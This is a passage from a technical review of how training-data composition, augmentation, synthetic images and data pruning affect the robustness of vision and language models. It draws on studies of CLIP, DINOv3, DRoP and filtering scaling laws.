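| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, with 13 million swapped for renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Natural images, with 16 million swapped for renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

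Swapping in 16 million renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by about one point. By the classifiers' estimate, 8% to 14% of the random web images were renditions, or roughly 4.5 to 8 million. The model trained on those images still did nearly as well as the one trained with 16 million renditions. Ambiguous images, such as photographs with large drawn elements, may have helped it. Even so, the benefit of adding renditions seems to shrink quickly after the first few million.

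An earlier study removed the training images that most resembled the test images, but this left many other renditions in the data. CLIP's accuracy on renditions hardly fell, which seemed to show that it could generalise to new styles. The researchers later ran their classifiers on the earlier study's datasets and found that at least 11 million renditions remained.

On most of the cleaned rendition tests, models trained only on natural images had about 40% of the accuracy of models trained on the same number of random web images. This ratio stayed stable from 4 million to 57 million images, so within that range more photographs did not make up for missing drawings. The researchers expect the same with larger datasets, but this is a long extrapolation because the largest web datasets now have over a thousand times as many images.

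Photographs did help somewhat, since an accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance, which is at most 0.5% on these tests. Part of that accuracy may come from renditions the classifier missed, because at 98% precision about a million of the 57 million images could be something other than natural. Better evidence comes from a second experiment, in which the researchers added renditions to natural datasets of several sizes. Models trained with larger natural datasets needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. Models evidently learn features from photographs that carry over to drawings once they have seen some drawings.

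The researchers also looked for the mixture with the best average accuracy across both kinds of test. The paper's text gives the best ratio as between one and three natural images per rendition, but a figure caption gives it as between one and three renditions per natural image. Either way, renditions should make up at least a quarter of the data, roughly two to three times their share of the web. This assumes that the two kinds of test matter equally, and a team that cared little about drawings would want fewer renditions.

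Drawings are an imperfect substitute for fog or sensor noise. The labelling rules classed blurred, grainy and low-resolution photographs as natural if their textures were still visible, so the "natural" dataset kept many ordinary corruptions. The experiment shows the effect of removing a visual style, but it does not show how well CLIP would handle noise if it had never been trained on any. The researchers also did not control which objects appeared in each dataset, so removing renditions may have removed most examples of some objects.

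Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, avoided the second problem. They began with mainly natural images and added images in other styles, keeping the mix of object classes, the model and the training process the same. They tested CLIP on styles absent from training, and on object classes it had never seen in a given style, though it had seen other classes in that style. They found that a variety of styles was essential for generalizing to both. Examples of some unusual styles can therefore help with others. If the same is true of weather, photographs of rain and snow may help somewhat in fog, but an experiment on drawings is not enough to show this.

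### Accuracy and the frequency of a concept

The experiment with drawings compares a dataset that includes a kind of image with one that mostly lacks it. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied how accuracy changes with the number of examples. They took 4,029 concepts, mostly objects but also scenes and activities, from 27 standard tests and counted how often each appeared in five collections, each with 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs.

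To count each concept, the researchers looked it up in an index of the caption words and used a tagging network to find it in the images. They counted only the pairs in which both the caption and the image matched. Requiring both matters because captions are unreliable. In 5% to 36% of the pairs, depending on the collection, the two searches had no concept in common.

Across CLIP models of several designs and sizes, accuracy on a concept rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of its count $n$:

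$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\log_{10} n.$$

Each tenfold increase in examples therefore raises accuracy by the same number of percentage points. Suppose that $b$ is 10 points, 100 examples give 40% accuracy, and the concept appears in one web image per million.

| Accuracy | Examples of the concept | Random web images needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 100 million |
| 50% | 1,000 | 1 billion |
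| 60% | 10,000 | 10 billion |
| 70% | 100,000 | 100 billion |

The rise from 50% to 60% takes 9,000 more examples. To get that many, a team would have to add nine billion random web images to its training set, but only 9,000 images if it could find the examples directly.

By the same formula, extra images help less when a concept is already common. A thousand more examples would raise accuracy by 3 points for a concept that already has 1,000, but by only 0.004 points for one that has a million. The formula cannot hold at the extremes. Accuracy stops at 100%, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the formula cannot predict accuracy for a concept that is missing from the data.

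Udandarao and colleagues tested two other explanations for why models do better on frequent concepts. One was that the training data contains close matches to those concepts' test images. They removed the 50 million images most similar to the tests from a collection of 200 million and trained again. Accuracy fell substantially, but the models still did better on frequent concepts. The other explanation was that the pattern depends on the particular mix of concepts found on the web, but it also held for models trained on 30 million synthetic image-text pairs with a very different mix.

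These controls leave open whether rare concepts are also harder. The rarest include the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, which look much like their close relatives. Frequency and difficulty may both affect accuracy, and comparisons between concepts don't separate their effects. Experiments that change the frequency of the same concept avoid this problem. Swapping photographs for drawings and rebalancing by cluster, which raised accuracy on rare categories, both suggest that frequency has a real effect, but neither experiment measures the slope $b$ for a single concept. Tagging errors also add some uncertainty, especially for look-alike species.

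A different web collection is unlikely to fix the shortage, because concepts that are rare in one collection tend to be rare in others. Concept counts in four of the collections were strongly correlated, with coefficients between 0.63 and 0.97, even though the collections differed greatly in size and filtering. More than two-thirds of the concepts had almost negligible counts relative to the size of the collections.

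Udandarao and colleagues chose the 290 rarest concepts for *Let It Wag!*, a test later used to evaluate rebalancing. All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. But among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet was associated with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as these models improved.

### What the critics of scale can claim

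This evidence contradicts the claim that larger datasets fail to help with rare cases. Accuracy rises with the number of examples, and a larger random sample contains more examples of almost everything. The experiment with 100 billion image-text pairs had already shown gains on rare places and languages, though critics can fairly say that these gains are slow.

At least for drawings, larger datasets help mostly, though not only, by including examples of the rare cases. Training on photographs reduced the number of drawings a model needed, and variety in some styles helped with others. The best web-trained models also handle most of the unfamiliar distortions in LAION-C better than people do, although background clues may explain part of that.

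The 2021 review raised the concern that a model needs to see every combination of conditions. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* reports an encouraging result for objects, that CLIP's performance on new combinations could be accurately predicted from how often each individual object appeared in training. If this carried over to imaging conditions, a team could worry less about rare combinations such as fog in the dark. That is uncertain, however, because two objects usually occupy different parts of a picture, whereas fog and darkness alter the same pixels and together may hide a sign that would be legible in either one alone.

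The claim that scale is wasteful has the best support. The web supplies renditions at about half the lowest share that worked well, and because returns are logarithmic, most new images go to concepts that barely benefit. The work on combinations recommends balancing how often objects occur, which is expected to improve CLIP without more data. Ghosh's method of choosing training batches by concept brought gains across 28 benchmarks. It can also favour images with many objects, so a team can suit the mix to its task.

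How much the waste matters depends on whether data or compute is scarce. Web images are cheap to collect but expensive to train on, while driving footage is expensive to record. A large random sample may also be the only source of conditions nobody has thought to search for.

### From one kind of noise to another

Logarithmic returns are less of an obstacle to augmentation, because it can supply a thousand artificial examples as easily as ten. But artificial examples may prepare a model only for more examples of the same kind. The best-known evidence of this comes from *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018).

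Each network learned from scratch to sort images into 16 broad classes, such as dogs, boats and clocks, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. It trained on images with one kind of distortion, at the same range of strengths as in the tests. The networks beat people by a wide margin on the distortion they had trained on. On other distortions, the training usually made little difference and sometimes did harm. The starkest case involved two kinds of noise that look much alike to a person. Uniform noise shifts each pixel by a random amount, and salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. A network trained on either one performed close to chance on the other.

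Training on a wider variety of distortions did not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained two further networks on eight distortions each, leaving out one of the two kinds of noise. Both networks did well on all eight, but they scored about 11% to 14% on the omitted noise, while a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

Some of the difficulty may come from how the researchers made the images. They always converted an image to grey and cut its contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise. The network trained without uniform noise had been trained on grey images and on low-contrast images, but not on noise combined with either. This cannot explain all of the difficulty, but it makes the test harder than the name of the distortion suggests.

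The main reason to think that better transfer is possible is that people achieve it. Geirhos and colleagues ran 82,880 trials in which people saw each image for a fifth of a second. People did better than three standard networks on nearly every distortion, including many that they can hardly have met in ordinary life, so the images alone do not explain the networks' failure. The experiment does not show whether the cause is the architecture, the data or the training procedure.

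Later results are better. Training with Gaussian noise also helped with other corruptions, and AugMix helped with noise and blur although it used neither. But AugMix may have helped simply because some of its edits resemble the corruptions in the test.

### Perceptual similarity

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie tested this explanation in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021). They noticed that AugMix averages shifted copies of an image, which looks rather like motion blur. AugMix also uses solarisation, which inserts bright pixels much as impulse noise does. Training may therefore include close substitutes for the test corruptions even when researchers exclude those corruptions by name.

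To measure the resemblance, they used a network that had trained on ordinary images. Let $\hat f(x)$ be the values in its last hidden layer for image $x$. They describe an edit $t$ by the average change it makes to those values:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big].$$

Two edits are perceptually similar if they change the network's features in similar ways, even if they alter the pixels by different means. An augmentation method produces many random edits, so Mintun and colleagues took a large sample $A$ of them and measured how close the nearest one came to the average corruption:

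$$d = \min_{a \in A}\big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\rVert.$$

They call this the minimal sample distance. In their calculations, $A$ contained 100,000 edits.

Measuring distance from the nearest edit instead of the average edit can change which method ranks as closer to motion blur. Suppose edits lie along a line, with motion blur at 10. One method always produces edits at 7, so its minimal sample distance is 3. Another spreads its edits evenly between −10 and 10. Its average edit is at 0, further from motion blur than 7 is, but its nearest edit is almost at 10, so its minimal sample distance is close to zero.

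Mintun and colleagues preferred the nearest edit to the average because a small proportion of similar training examples was enough in their test. They trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, then tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until the share of impulse noise in the training mixture was almost zero, perhaps because networks can memorise rare examples. For a team choosing training data, this suggests that including a condition at all matters far more than matching its real frequency. However, the test used small CIFAR-10 images, and 1% of that training set is still 500 images in each pass.

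The researchers then trained networks with 512 augmentation methods, one for every subset of nine basic edits. Networks generally made fewer errors on a corruption when the augmentation method was closer to it. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruption types in CIFAR-10-C. The measure worked badly for brightness. It also failed to predict how well AutoAugment, a method with automatically chosen edits, would do on fog, so it may be unreliable for weather.

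If similarity explains success on ImageNet-C, gains should shrink on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions, including warps, sparkles and wave patterns, and selected the ten least similar to the old ones. They adjusted the severities until a network with ordinary training had about the same error on both sets, 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on the new one, ImageNet-$\bar{C}$. The table shows by how many percentage points each method reduced these errors.

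| Method | Reduction on ImageNet-C | Reduction on ImageNet-$\bar{C}$ |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Adversarial noise training | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 17.1 | 9.4 |

DeepAugment alters images by disturbing a network's internal representation of them. The last two rows are less exact because other research groups trained those networks with different settings.

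AugMix kept about 60% of its benefit on the new corruptions and Patch Gaussian kept only an eighth, although the two looked equally good on ImageNet-C alone. Methods with a wider range of edits generally kept more of their benefit, as one would expect if a wider range is more likely to include an edit close to a new corruption.

The averages still overstate how much some methods help. Much of the improvement came from one new type of noise, on which AugMix lowered the error from 68.6% to 43.2%. Without that type and a checkerboard pattern, the average error would have been 57.4% with ordinary training, 57.3% with AutoAugment, 57.2% with Patch Gaussian and 54.3% with AugMix. No method helped much with one kind of sparkle, on which even DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error by only about two percentage points.

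Five networks that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no such pattern. From the old test to the new one, changes in their error ranged from a fall of 3.4 points to a rise of 1.1. One of them, which had trained on a huge collection of loosely labelled photographs, had an error of 38.1% on the old test and 39.2% on the new one. Its robustness carried over almost completely to the new corruptions, which is evidence for the value of large datasets. The networks also differ in size and design, so the data may not explain all of that robustness.

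These results partly answer the 2021 review's objection to augmentation. Engineers don't have to simulate every condition exactly, since one simple edit may protect against several corruptions that resemble it. Mintun and colleagues also found that adding dissimilar edits did little harm as long as a similar one was present, so a broad mixture is a sensible precaution. But a team can't tell whether its mixture includes an edit that resembles a condition it has never measured.

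Similarity may also explain why researchers disagree about whether artificial corruptions prepare models for natural ones. Mintun and colleagues point out that two groups had reached opposite conclusions using different corruptions and photographs. One group may have tested a closer match. To check the match for fog, a team could compare the feature changes caused by its software with those between clear and foggy photographs of the same road. This would require some real foggy photographs, but many fewer than training would.

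### Generated images compared with real ones

An image generator learns what foggy roads look like from its own training data, and information theory sets a limit on what it can add. Let $W$ be the world, $D$ the real images that trained the generator and $S$ the images it produces. If $S$ depends on the world only through $D$, then

$$I(W; S) \leq I(W; D),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Generated images can't reveal more about real fog than the generator's training images did.

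A model trained on images generated for a particular task can still beat one trained on the entire web collection that the generator was trained on. This doesn't break the limit. Most of the web collection is irrelevant to the task, while all the generated images are relevant, so the advantage may come entirely from the choice of subject. A fair comparison would use the real photographs that best match the task, retrieved from the same web collection.

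Suppose that such a collection has two billion images, of which 400 show street signs in fog. Retrieval would give a team those 400 real photographs. The generator could produce 400,000 pictures by combining what it learned from the same 400 with what it learned from fog in other places, such as harbours and mountains. If it combines these correctly, it can show many more signs in fog than anyone has photographed, but a mistake would be repeated thousands of times. Retrieval avoids that risk where real photographs are plentiful, while generation has more to offer where they are few, provided that the generator can draw the condition at all.

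An image generator is least reliable for rare conditions, which are the ones a team most needs it to supply. Udandarao and colleagues tested 24 text-to-image models as well as CLIP, and found that the quality of the generated images also rose with the logarithm of a concept's frequency. Three of the models often failed on the rarest concepts. They drew the wrong thing when prompted for a bird called the chuck-will's-widow, and some could not draw an ocarina.

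The limit applies only to what comes from the generator's training images. The formula for artificial fog uses the physics of scattered light, which need not be in any photograph. A simulator contains its programmers' knowledge of roads and cameras. A language model that writes the descriptions may have learned from text that drivers in fog turn on their lights. Augmentation and synthetic data can teach a model something new when somebody adds knowledge from outside the images, so a team can ask where any such method's information about fog comes from.

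### Training repeatedly on generated images

Training a new image generator on generated images can also cause a decline that researchers call model collapse, which affects rare conditions first.

Suppose that fog affects one image in 10,000, that every dataset has 10,000 images, and that each generator reproduces the frequencies in its training set perfectly. The first dataset contains real photographs, and each later one comes from a generator that learned from the dataset before. The expected number of foggy images is always one, but the actual number varies by chance. If it ever reaches zero, fog is gone for good, because no later generator has seen any. Let $q_t$ be the probability that this has happened by dataset $t$. Each foggy image leaves one successor on average in the next dataset, so to a close approximation

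$$q_{t+1} = e^{\,q_t - 1}, \qquad q_0 = 0.$$

The probability is 37% for the first dataset, 53% for the second, 73% for the fifth and 84% for the tenth. A condition that affects a tenth of the images would not be at risk. After ten datasets, its share would typically have changed by only about one percentage point.

Real generators may do worse than this perfect one. Many make images more realistic by reducing their variety, and people tend to keep the most attractive results. If each generator produced fog only 90% as often as it appeared in its training set, fog's expected share would fall by about two-thirds over ten rounds, even in datasets too large for fog to disappear by chance.

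The calculation assumes that each dataset replaces the last. If a team keeps its real photographs and adds generated ones, the tenth generator can still learn from a foggy photograph in the first dataset. That photograph's share may shrink as the dataset grows, but the team can correct this by giving it more weight or generating more foggy pictures. People or classifiers can also discard faulty pictures before the next round. These measures don't help if none of the original photographs contained fog.

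Collapse is therefore a poor objection to using synthetic data once, from a generator trained on real photographs, as in deliberate practice. It applies more to relying on ever-larger web crawls, which increasingly mix generated images with photographs. If 40% of newly collected images were synthetic and none of those showed a given condition, a team would need about 1.7 times as many new images to get the same number of real examples of it. A manufacturer that trains on footage from its own cameras doesn't have this problem.

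## Whether a selected dataset can replace a larger one

If most images in a large dataset barely help, a team should be able to discard them and train on the rest, for example by using a selector to keep ten million images from a pool of 100 million. Whether this works depends on what the selected set is compared with.

| Comparison | Selected data | Alternative | What a win would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
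| Equal numbers of examples | 10 million selected images | 10 million random images | The selector chooses better than chance |
| Equal training compute | Ten passes through the selected images | One pass through the pool | Selection makes better use of a fixed training budget |
| Subset against whole pool | Selected images, with as much training as helps | The whole pool, with as much training as helps | The model did not need the discarded images |

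A selected subset can beat a random subset of the same size and still be a poor replacement for the full dataset. The tenth of NABirds chosen in *Mind the Tail* beat a random tenth by seven points but fell 37 points short of the full dataset.

None of the three comparisons includes the resources needed to collect the pool or run the selector. Siméoni and colleagues chose about 1.7 billion images for DINOv3 from a pool of about 17 billion Instagram images. They used DINOv2 embeddings to group the pool into 200 million clusters, then grouped those clusters in four more rounds, ending with 25,000. The first phase of training ran for a million steps of 4,096 images, or about 4.1 billion images counting repeats. The pool was about four times that size, although embedding an image takes far less computation than training on it.

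Many selectors also need a preliminary model trained on the whole dataset. If training that model takes as much compute as an ordinary run and the selector then discards 20% of the data, each later run uses a fifth less compute, so the team breaks even after five runs. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) suggests spreading the initial compute across many models by creating "foundation datasets", carefully selected collections that could train all of them. A car manufacturer that discards footage after recording it still pays for the driving, though it can save on labelling if the selector works without labels.

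### Pruning and the power law

As a dataset grows, test error often follows a power law,

$$\text{error} \propto n^{-\nu},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\nu$ is often close to zero. Reducing the error from 3% to 2% might take ten times as much data, which corresponds to a $\nu$ of about 0.18. Sorscher and colleagues called this kind of scaling "extremely weak and unsustainable". They asked whether pruning, which removes the least useful examples from a dataset, could improve on it.

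Random data can be very redundant. Suppose that a classifier has to learn the density of fog, on a scale from 0 to 1, above which a sign becomes illegible. With 1,000 random photographs, the nearest ones on either side of the boundary are about 0.002 apart on average. A team could discard the other 998, because they give no further information about where the boundary is. But to find a pair only 0.0002 apart, the team would need a pool of about 10,000 photographs, even if it then pruned them to two.

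Sorscher and colleagues studied a version with many dimensions. A "teacher" labels random inputs $x$ according to which side of a flat boundary they fall on:

$$y = \text{sign}(T \cdot x).$$

A "student" then has to recover the teacher's direction $T$ from the labelled examples. To decide which examples to keep, a second student, the probe, trains briefly on all of them. If its direction is $J$, it gives each example a margin of

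$$m = J \cdot (y\,x).$$

Hard examples, which lie close to the probe's boundary or on the wrong side of it, have the smallest margins. The algorithm keeps the fraction $f$ of examples with the smallest margins and trains a new student on them.

With random data, the student's error falls in proportion to $1/n$. If the probe ranks the examples perfectly, pruning to a fixed fraction makes the error fall exponentially at first, but eventually it falls in proportion to $1/n$ again. To keep the exponential rate, a team has to prune a larger share as the pool grows. This rate is measured against the number of examples kept, so it does not mean that the team can collect exponentially less data.

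An imperfect probe limits the benefit of selection because it selects examples near its own boundary, and some of these are far from the true one. If the probe's direction differs from the teacher's by 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of a very large pool brings no further improvement. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%.

Hard examples are useful only when the team has plenty of data. An easy example, multiplied by its label, has a large component in the teacher's direction, so adding up a modest number of them gives a rough estimate of that direction. A hard example is almost at right angles to the teacher's direction, so a student trained on only a few mostly fits components that have nothing to do with the label. Once there is enough data for a rough estimate, hard examples add the detail that easy ones lack.

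Sorscher and colleagues found the same switch in a small network trained on CIFAR-10. It may also explain why methods that favoured difficult images did worse than random selection with a tenth of NABirds. A team with little footage would do better to include plenty of clear signs before adding the foggiest ones. The theory also assumes that the teacher labels everything correctly, but some of the hardest images in a real dataset have wrong labels.

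### Pruning real datasets

In experiments on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a dataset of house numbers, error fell faster than a power law as the pruned datasets grew. The savings on ImageNet were smaller than the theory might suggest. Even with the best scores for ranking images, Sorscher and colleagues could remove only about 20% of them without losing accuracy. ImageNet may be an unusually hard case, because its creators had already filtered out many uninformative images.

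The best existing score was Feldman and Zhang's measure of memorisation, which required training 2,000 models. Sorscher and colleagues proposed a score that needs much less compute and no labels. It clusters image embeddings and treats images far from the nearest centroid as hard. It matched the memorisation score until they had removed 20% to 30% of the images.

Much more of a dataset could be pruned when the model had already been trained on other data. A network pretrained on all of ImageNet and then fine-tuned on a selected tenth of CIFAR-10 did at least as well as one fine-tuned on all of CIFAR-10. The tenth could replace the full dataset because the network had already learned the basics from a much larger one.

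Ayed and Hayou tested the theory's main prediction in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023). They argue that methods that rank examples by score are generally unsuitable for keeping 30% or less of a dataset, because performance drops sharply. The exponential rate depends on keeping ever smaller fractions, so they conclude that these methods cannot beat the power law in this range. They also showed that adding randomly chosen examples to the selection improves average performance, which fits the theory's prediction that training on hard examples alone can hurt performance.

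### How repeated data loses value

A small selected dataset also becomes less useful as a model trains on it repeatedly. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, trained CLIP models on a pool of 128 million image-text pairs. One common filter, which keeps the pairs whose image and caption match best according to an existing CLIP model, left about a tenth of the pool.

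When both models trained on 128 million pairs, counting repeats, filtering raised average accuracy over 18 tasks by 7.5 points. The filtered model saw each of its pairs ten times, and the unfiltered model saw each of its pairs once. The advantage shrank with more training. Beyond about 450 million pairs, when the filtered model had seen each of its pairs about 35 times, the unfiltered pool gave better results.

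Goyal and colleagues explain the reversal with a modified power law. In their formula, error falls with the number of examples seen as $an^b + d$, where a more negative $b$ means more useful data. They assume that $b$ shrinks each time the model sees the same example again:

$$b_{k+1} = b\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k/\tau}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of earlier viewings and $\tau$ is the number of repeats that halve the value. They estimated $b$ at $-0.18$ for the best tenth of the pool, as ranked by a score that ignores text inside the images, and $-0.10$ for the fourth-best tenth. If $\tau$ is 4, the best tenth has values of $-0.18$, $-0.15$, $-0.13$, $-0.11$ and $-0.09$ on its first five passes. By the fifth pass, a new example from the fourth-best tenth is more useful than a repeated example from the best tenth.

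The best amount of filtering therefore depends on the training budget. The fitted curves predict the best ImageNet accuracy from the top tenth of the pool for budgets below 100 million examples, from the top fifth up to 350 million, and from the top 30% beyond that. Goyal and colleagues warn that these values may not hold for a pool 100 times as large. CLIP learns by comparing the pairs in a batch with one another, so a larger pool offers many more comparisons, and its examples may become less useful more slowly as they are repeated.

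Rare images also become less useful with repetition. A sampler can give fog a large share of training by using 500 foggy images 35 times each, but the model may learn little from the later repeats. Filtering for quality could make the shortage of rare images worse. If fog nearly hides a stop sign, an existing CLIP model may give the image a low score for matching the caption "stop sign", and the filter would discard an example the team needs.

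### Filtering at large budgets

The most direct recent test comes from language models. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) made the third comparison, a subset against the whole pool. They defined the value of a dataset $D$ as the lowest loss that any combination of model size $M$ and training length $N$ could reach:

$$L^*(D) = \min_{M,\,N}\; \ell(D, M, N).$$

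Researchers took a random sample of 670 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. They applied five standard filters, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the text, and trained models of many sizes on each version.

With small training budgets, the unfiltered text gave the worst results. A model with 15 million parameters seemed unlikely ever to do better with it than with text from the four less strict filters. Models with 330 million parameters or more did better with the unfiltered text than with any of the five filtered versions, but only after many passes through the data.

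Mohri and colleagues also shuffled the words in other web pages and added up to eight times as much of this text as the original sample contained. The 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with the shuffled pages than without them, except at the largest amount, where its loss was still falling. Shuffled pages still contain some information, since related words such as "France" and "Paris" remain in the same document.

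In experiments with samples of up to ten billion tokens, the compute needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text grew predictably with sample size. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on an entire pool of 240 trillion tokens may become the best choice at around $10^{30}$ operations, enough to train a model of about 70 trillion parameters with ten passes through the pool. Filtering should still help with less compute, so the estimate is more a forecast about very large models than advice for most teams.

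In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) found that better data helped a lot at small compute budgets. They combined model designs and public text collections from 2019 to 2025 and trained each combination with up to $10^{19}$ operations. At that budget, newer data reduced the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12.0, and newer model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The newer collections were also much larger, so selection accounts for only part of the gain. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well as good.

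These experiments mostly compared keeping text with discarding it. A team can instead keep the whole pool and change how often the model sees each part, as Liang and colleagues did when they drew a new sample from every cluster in each epoch. Mohri and colleagues did not weight their data this way, so their result is not evidence against rebalancing. They also measured loss mainly on clean English text, and a filter that keeps only English would hurt results much more on a test in Telugu.

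### DINOv3's selected images

DINOv3 compares selected and unselected images at a much larger scale. Siméoni and colleagues trained models for 200,000 steps on four datasets: the raw Instagram pool, a balanced selection from its clusters, images retrieved for their similarity to existing datasets, and a mixture that also included public collections.

| Training data | ImageNet | ObjectNet | iNaturalist | Paris landmarks |
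|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pool | 84.8 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Balanced clusters | 85.4 | 72.3 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Retrieved images | 86.7 | 70.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Full mixture | 87.2 | 72.8 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

Selection helped most with iNaturalist, which tests recognition of plant and animal species, and with finding other photographs of the same Paris landmark. Both tests cover many specific subjects, most of which are probably scarce on Instagram. The gain on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and settings, was only 2.5 points. ObjectNet is the closest of the four tests to the rare conditions in the 2021 review, but none of the four measures performance under noise, blur or fog.

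The mixture had some advantage on ImageNet because it included ImageNet's training images. In the main training run, a tenth of the batches came from ImageNet alone. On a simpler ImageNet test that labels each image by its nearest neighbours, the balanced clusters scored slightly below the raw pool (79.4 against 80.1).

The comparison was also short enough to favour selection. At the usual batch size, 200,000 steps cover about 820 million images, or half of the balanced selection and a twentieth of the raw pool. Neither training run had to repeat images, so the comparison did not test whether the selected images become less useful with repetition. The results support selecting images when a team can train on only a small part of what it has collected. They do not show whether 1.7 billion selected images would match all 17 billion after much longer training.

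### Classes and groups that lose accuracy

Average accuracy can also hide which images a selector has removed. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) compared pruning methods by their accuracy on the worst class in *DRoP*. One method, Dynamic Uncertainty, keeps the images on which a model's confidence varies most during training. It gave perhaps the best average accuracy on CIFAR-100 with one network, but when it kept a tenth of the images, it removed some classes completely. It tended to cut classes that were already difficult for the model.

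Sorscher and colleagues had noticed a related problem on ImageNet, where every pruning score made the classes less balanced and reduced accuracy. They partly rebalanced the classes in all their ImageNet experiments, and in a preliminary check, they then found no substantial differences in how pruning affected individual classes. Using the scores without rebalancing might give a worse result.

Giving every class the same number of images is not always the best remedy, because some classes are harder than others. Vysogorets and colleagues illustrate this with two bell-shaped classes on a line. One is centred at $-1$ with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other at 1 with a standard deviation of 1. If the classes are equally common, the boundary with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8% of the first and 12.1% of the second. To equalise the errors, the training set should satisfy

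$$\frac{n_0}{n_1} = \frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples in each class and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Here that means two examples of the more spread-out class for each one of the other. Both errors are then 9.1%, and the average rises from about 8.5% to 9.1%.

How the team discards the extra examples also matters. Removing the easiest ones, near the centre of each class, keeps the examples around the boundary, so the boundary hardly moves. Removing random examples from the easier class moves the boundary towards that class.

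In a real dataset, a class's standard deviation is hard to measure reliably. DRoP uses the class's error instead. A preliminary model trains on the whole dataset, and a validation set gives its accuracy $r_k$ on each class $k$. The fraction to keep is

$$d_k = \frac{d\,(1 - r_k)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_k \frac{N_k}{N}(1 - r_k),$$

where $d$ is the fraction of the whole dataset to keep, $N_k$ the size of the class and $N$ the total. Suppose that two classes have 1,000 images each, the model gets 90% of one and 60% of the other right, and the team wants to keep half of the images. It would keep 200 from the easier class and 800 from the harder one, choosing at random within each. If the formula calls for more images than a class has, the algorithm keeps all of them and divides the remainder among the other classes.

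Removing half of CIFAR-100 in this way raised one network's accuracy on its worst class from 35.8% to 45.4% but lowered its average accuracy by just under six points. Keeping all the data and giving difficult classes more weight in the loss raised worst-class accuracy by only 5.7 points. This fits Byrd and Lipton's finding that removing images can change a network's predictions in ways that weighting the loss cannot undo.

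DRoP needs a full training run before it can discard any data, so it saves little computation when training a single model. It also needs labels for the classes it protects. To protect street signs in fog, a team would have to label the weather and treat those signs as a separate group, because fog is not a class of sign. Vysogorets and colleagues similarly treated combinations of bird and background in Waterbirds as groups, and worst-group accuracy improved substantially.

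Without such labels, the effect on small groups is hard to predict. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025), Dharmasiri and colleagues tested five ways of scoring examples and five rules for selecting examples by score on ten datasets with misleading clues. Selections that gave similar average accuracy often gave very different worst-group accuracy, depending on the score, the selection rule and the size of the subset. A manufacturer that compared two selected datasets only by average accuracy could easily pick the one that produces the worse model in fog.

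### The 2021 forecast and the record since

Datasets have kept growing since 2021, when Drenkow and colleagues doubted in a review that they could grow fast enough to close the robustness gap. CLIP's training set had 400 million image-text pairs that year, and four years later Wang and colleagues trained on 100 billion. Errors on ImageNet-C have also fallen a long way, though models and training methods changed along with the data.

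Language models provide a more continuous record. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. The loss is the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens in a text, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the token that actually comes next. The test text came from OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of the training data.

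*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the published losses, excluding OpenAI's internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. In natural logarithms, a fall of 0.156 means that the typical probability of the correct next token rises by about 17%. Anthropic's loss has also fallen over time, according to a curve its chief science officer published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

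The acceleration contradicts a simple forecast that the gains from scaling were about to end, but its causes are uncertain. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a series of LessWrong posts, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up, applying two years of research at once. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that pretraining loss had changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape may be a measurement artefact, but doubts it. The published losses do not separate the effect of more data from those of better data, larger models or better training methods.

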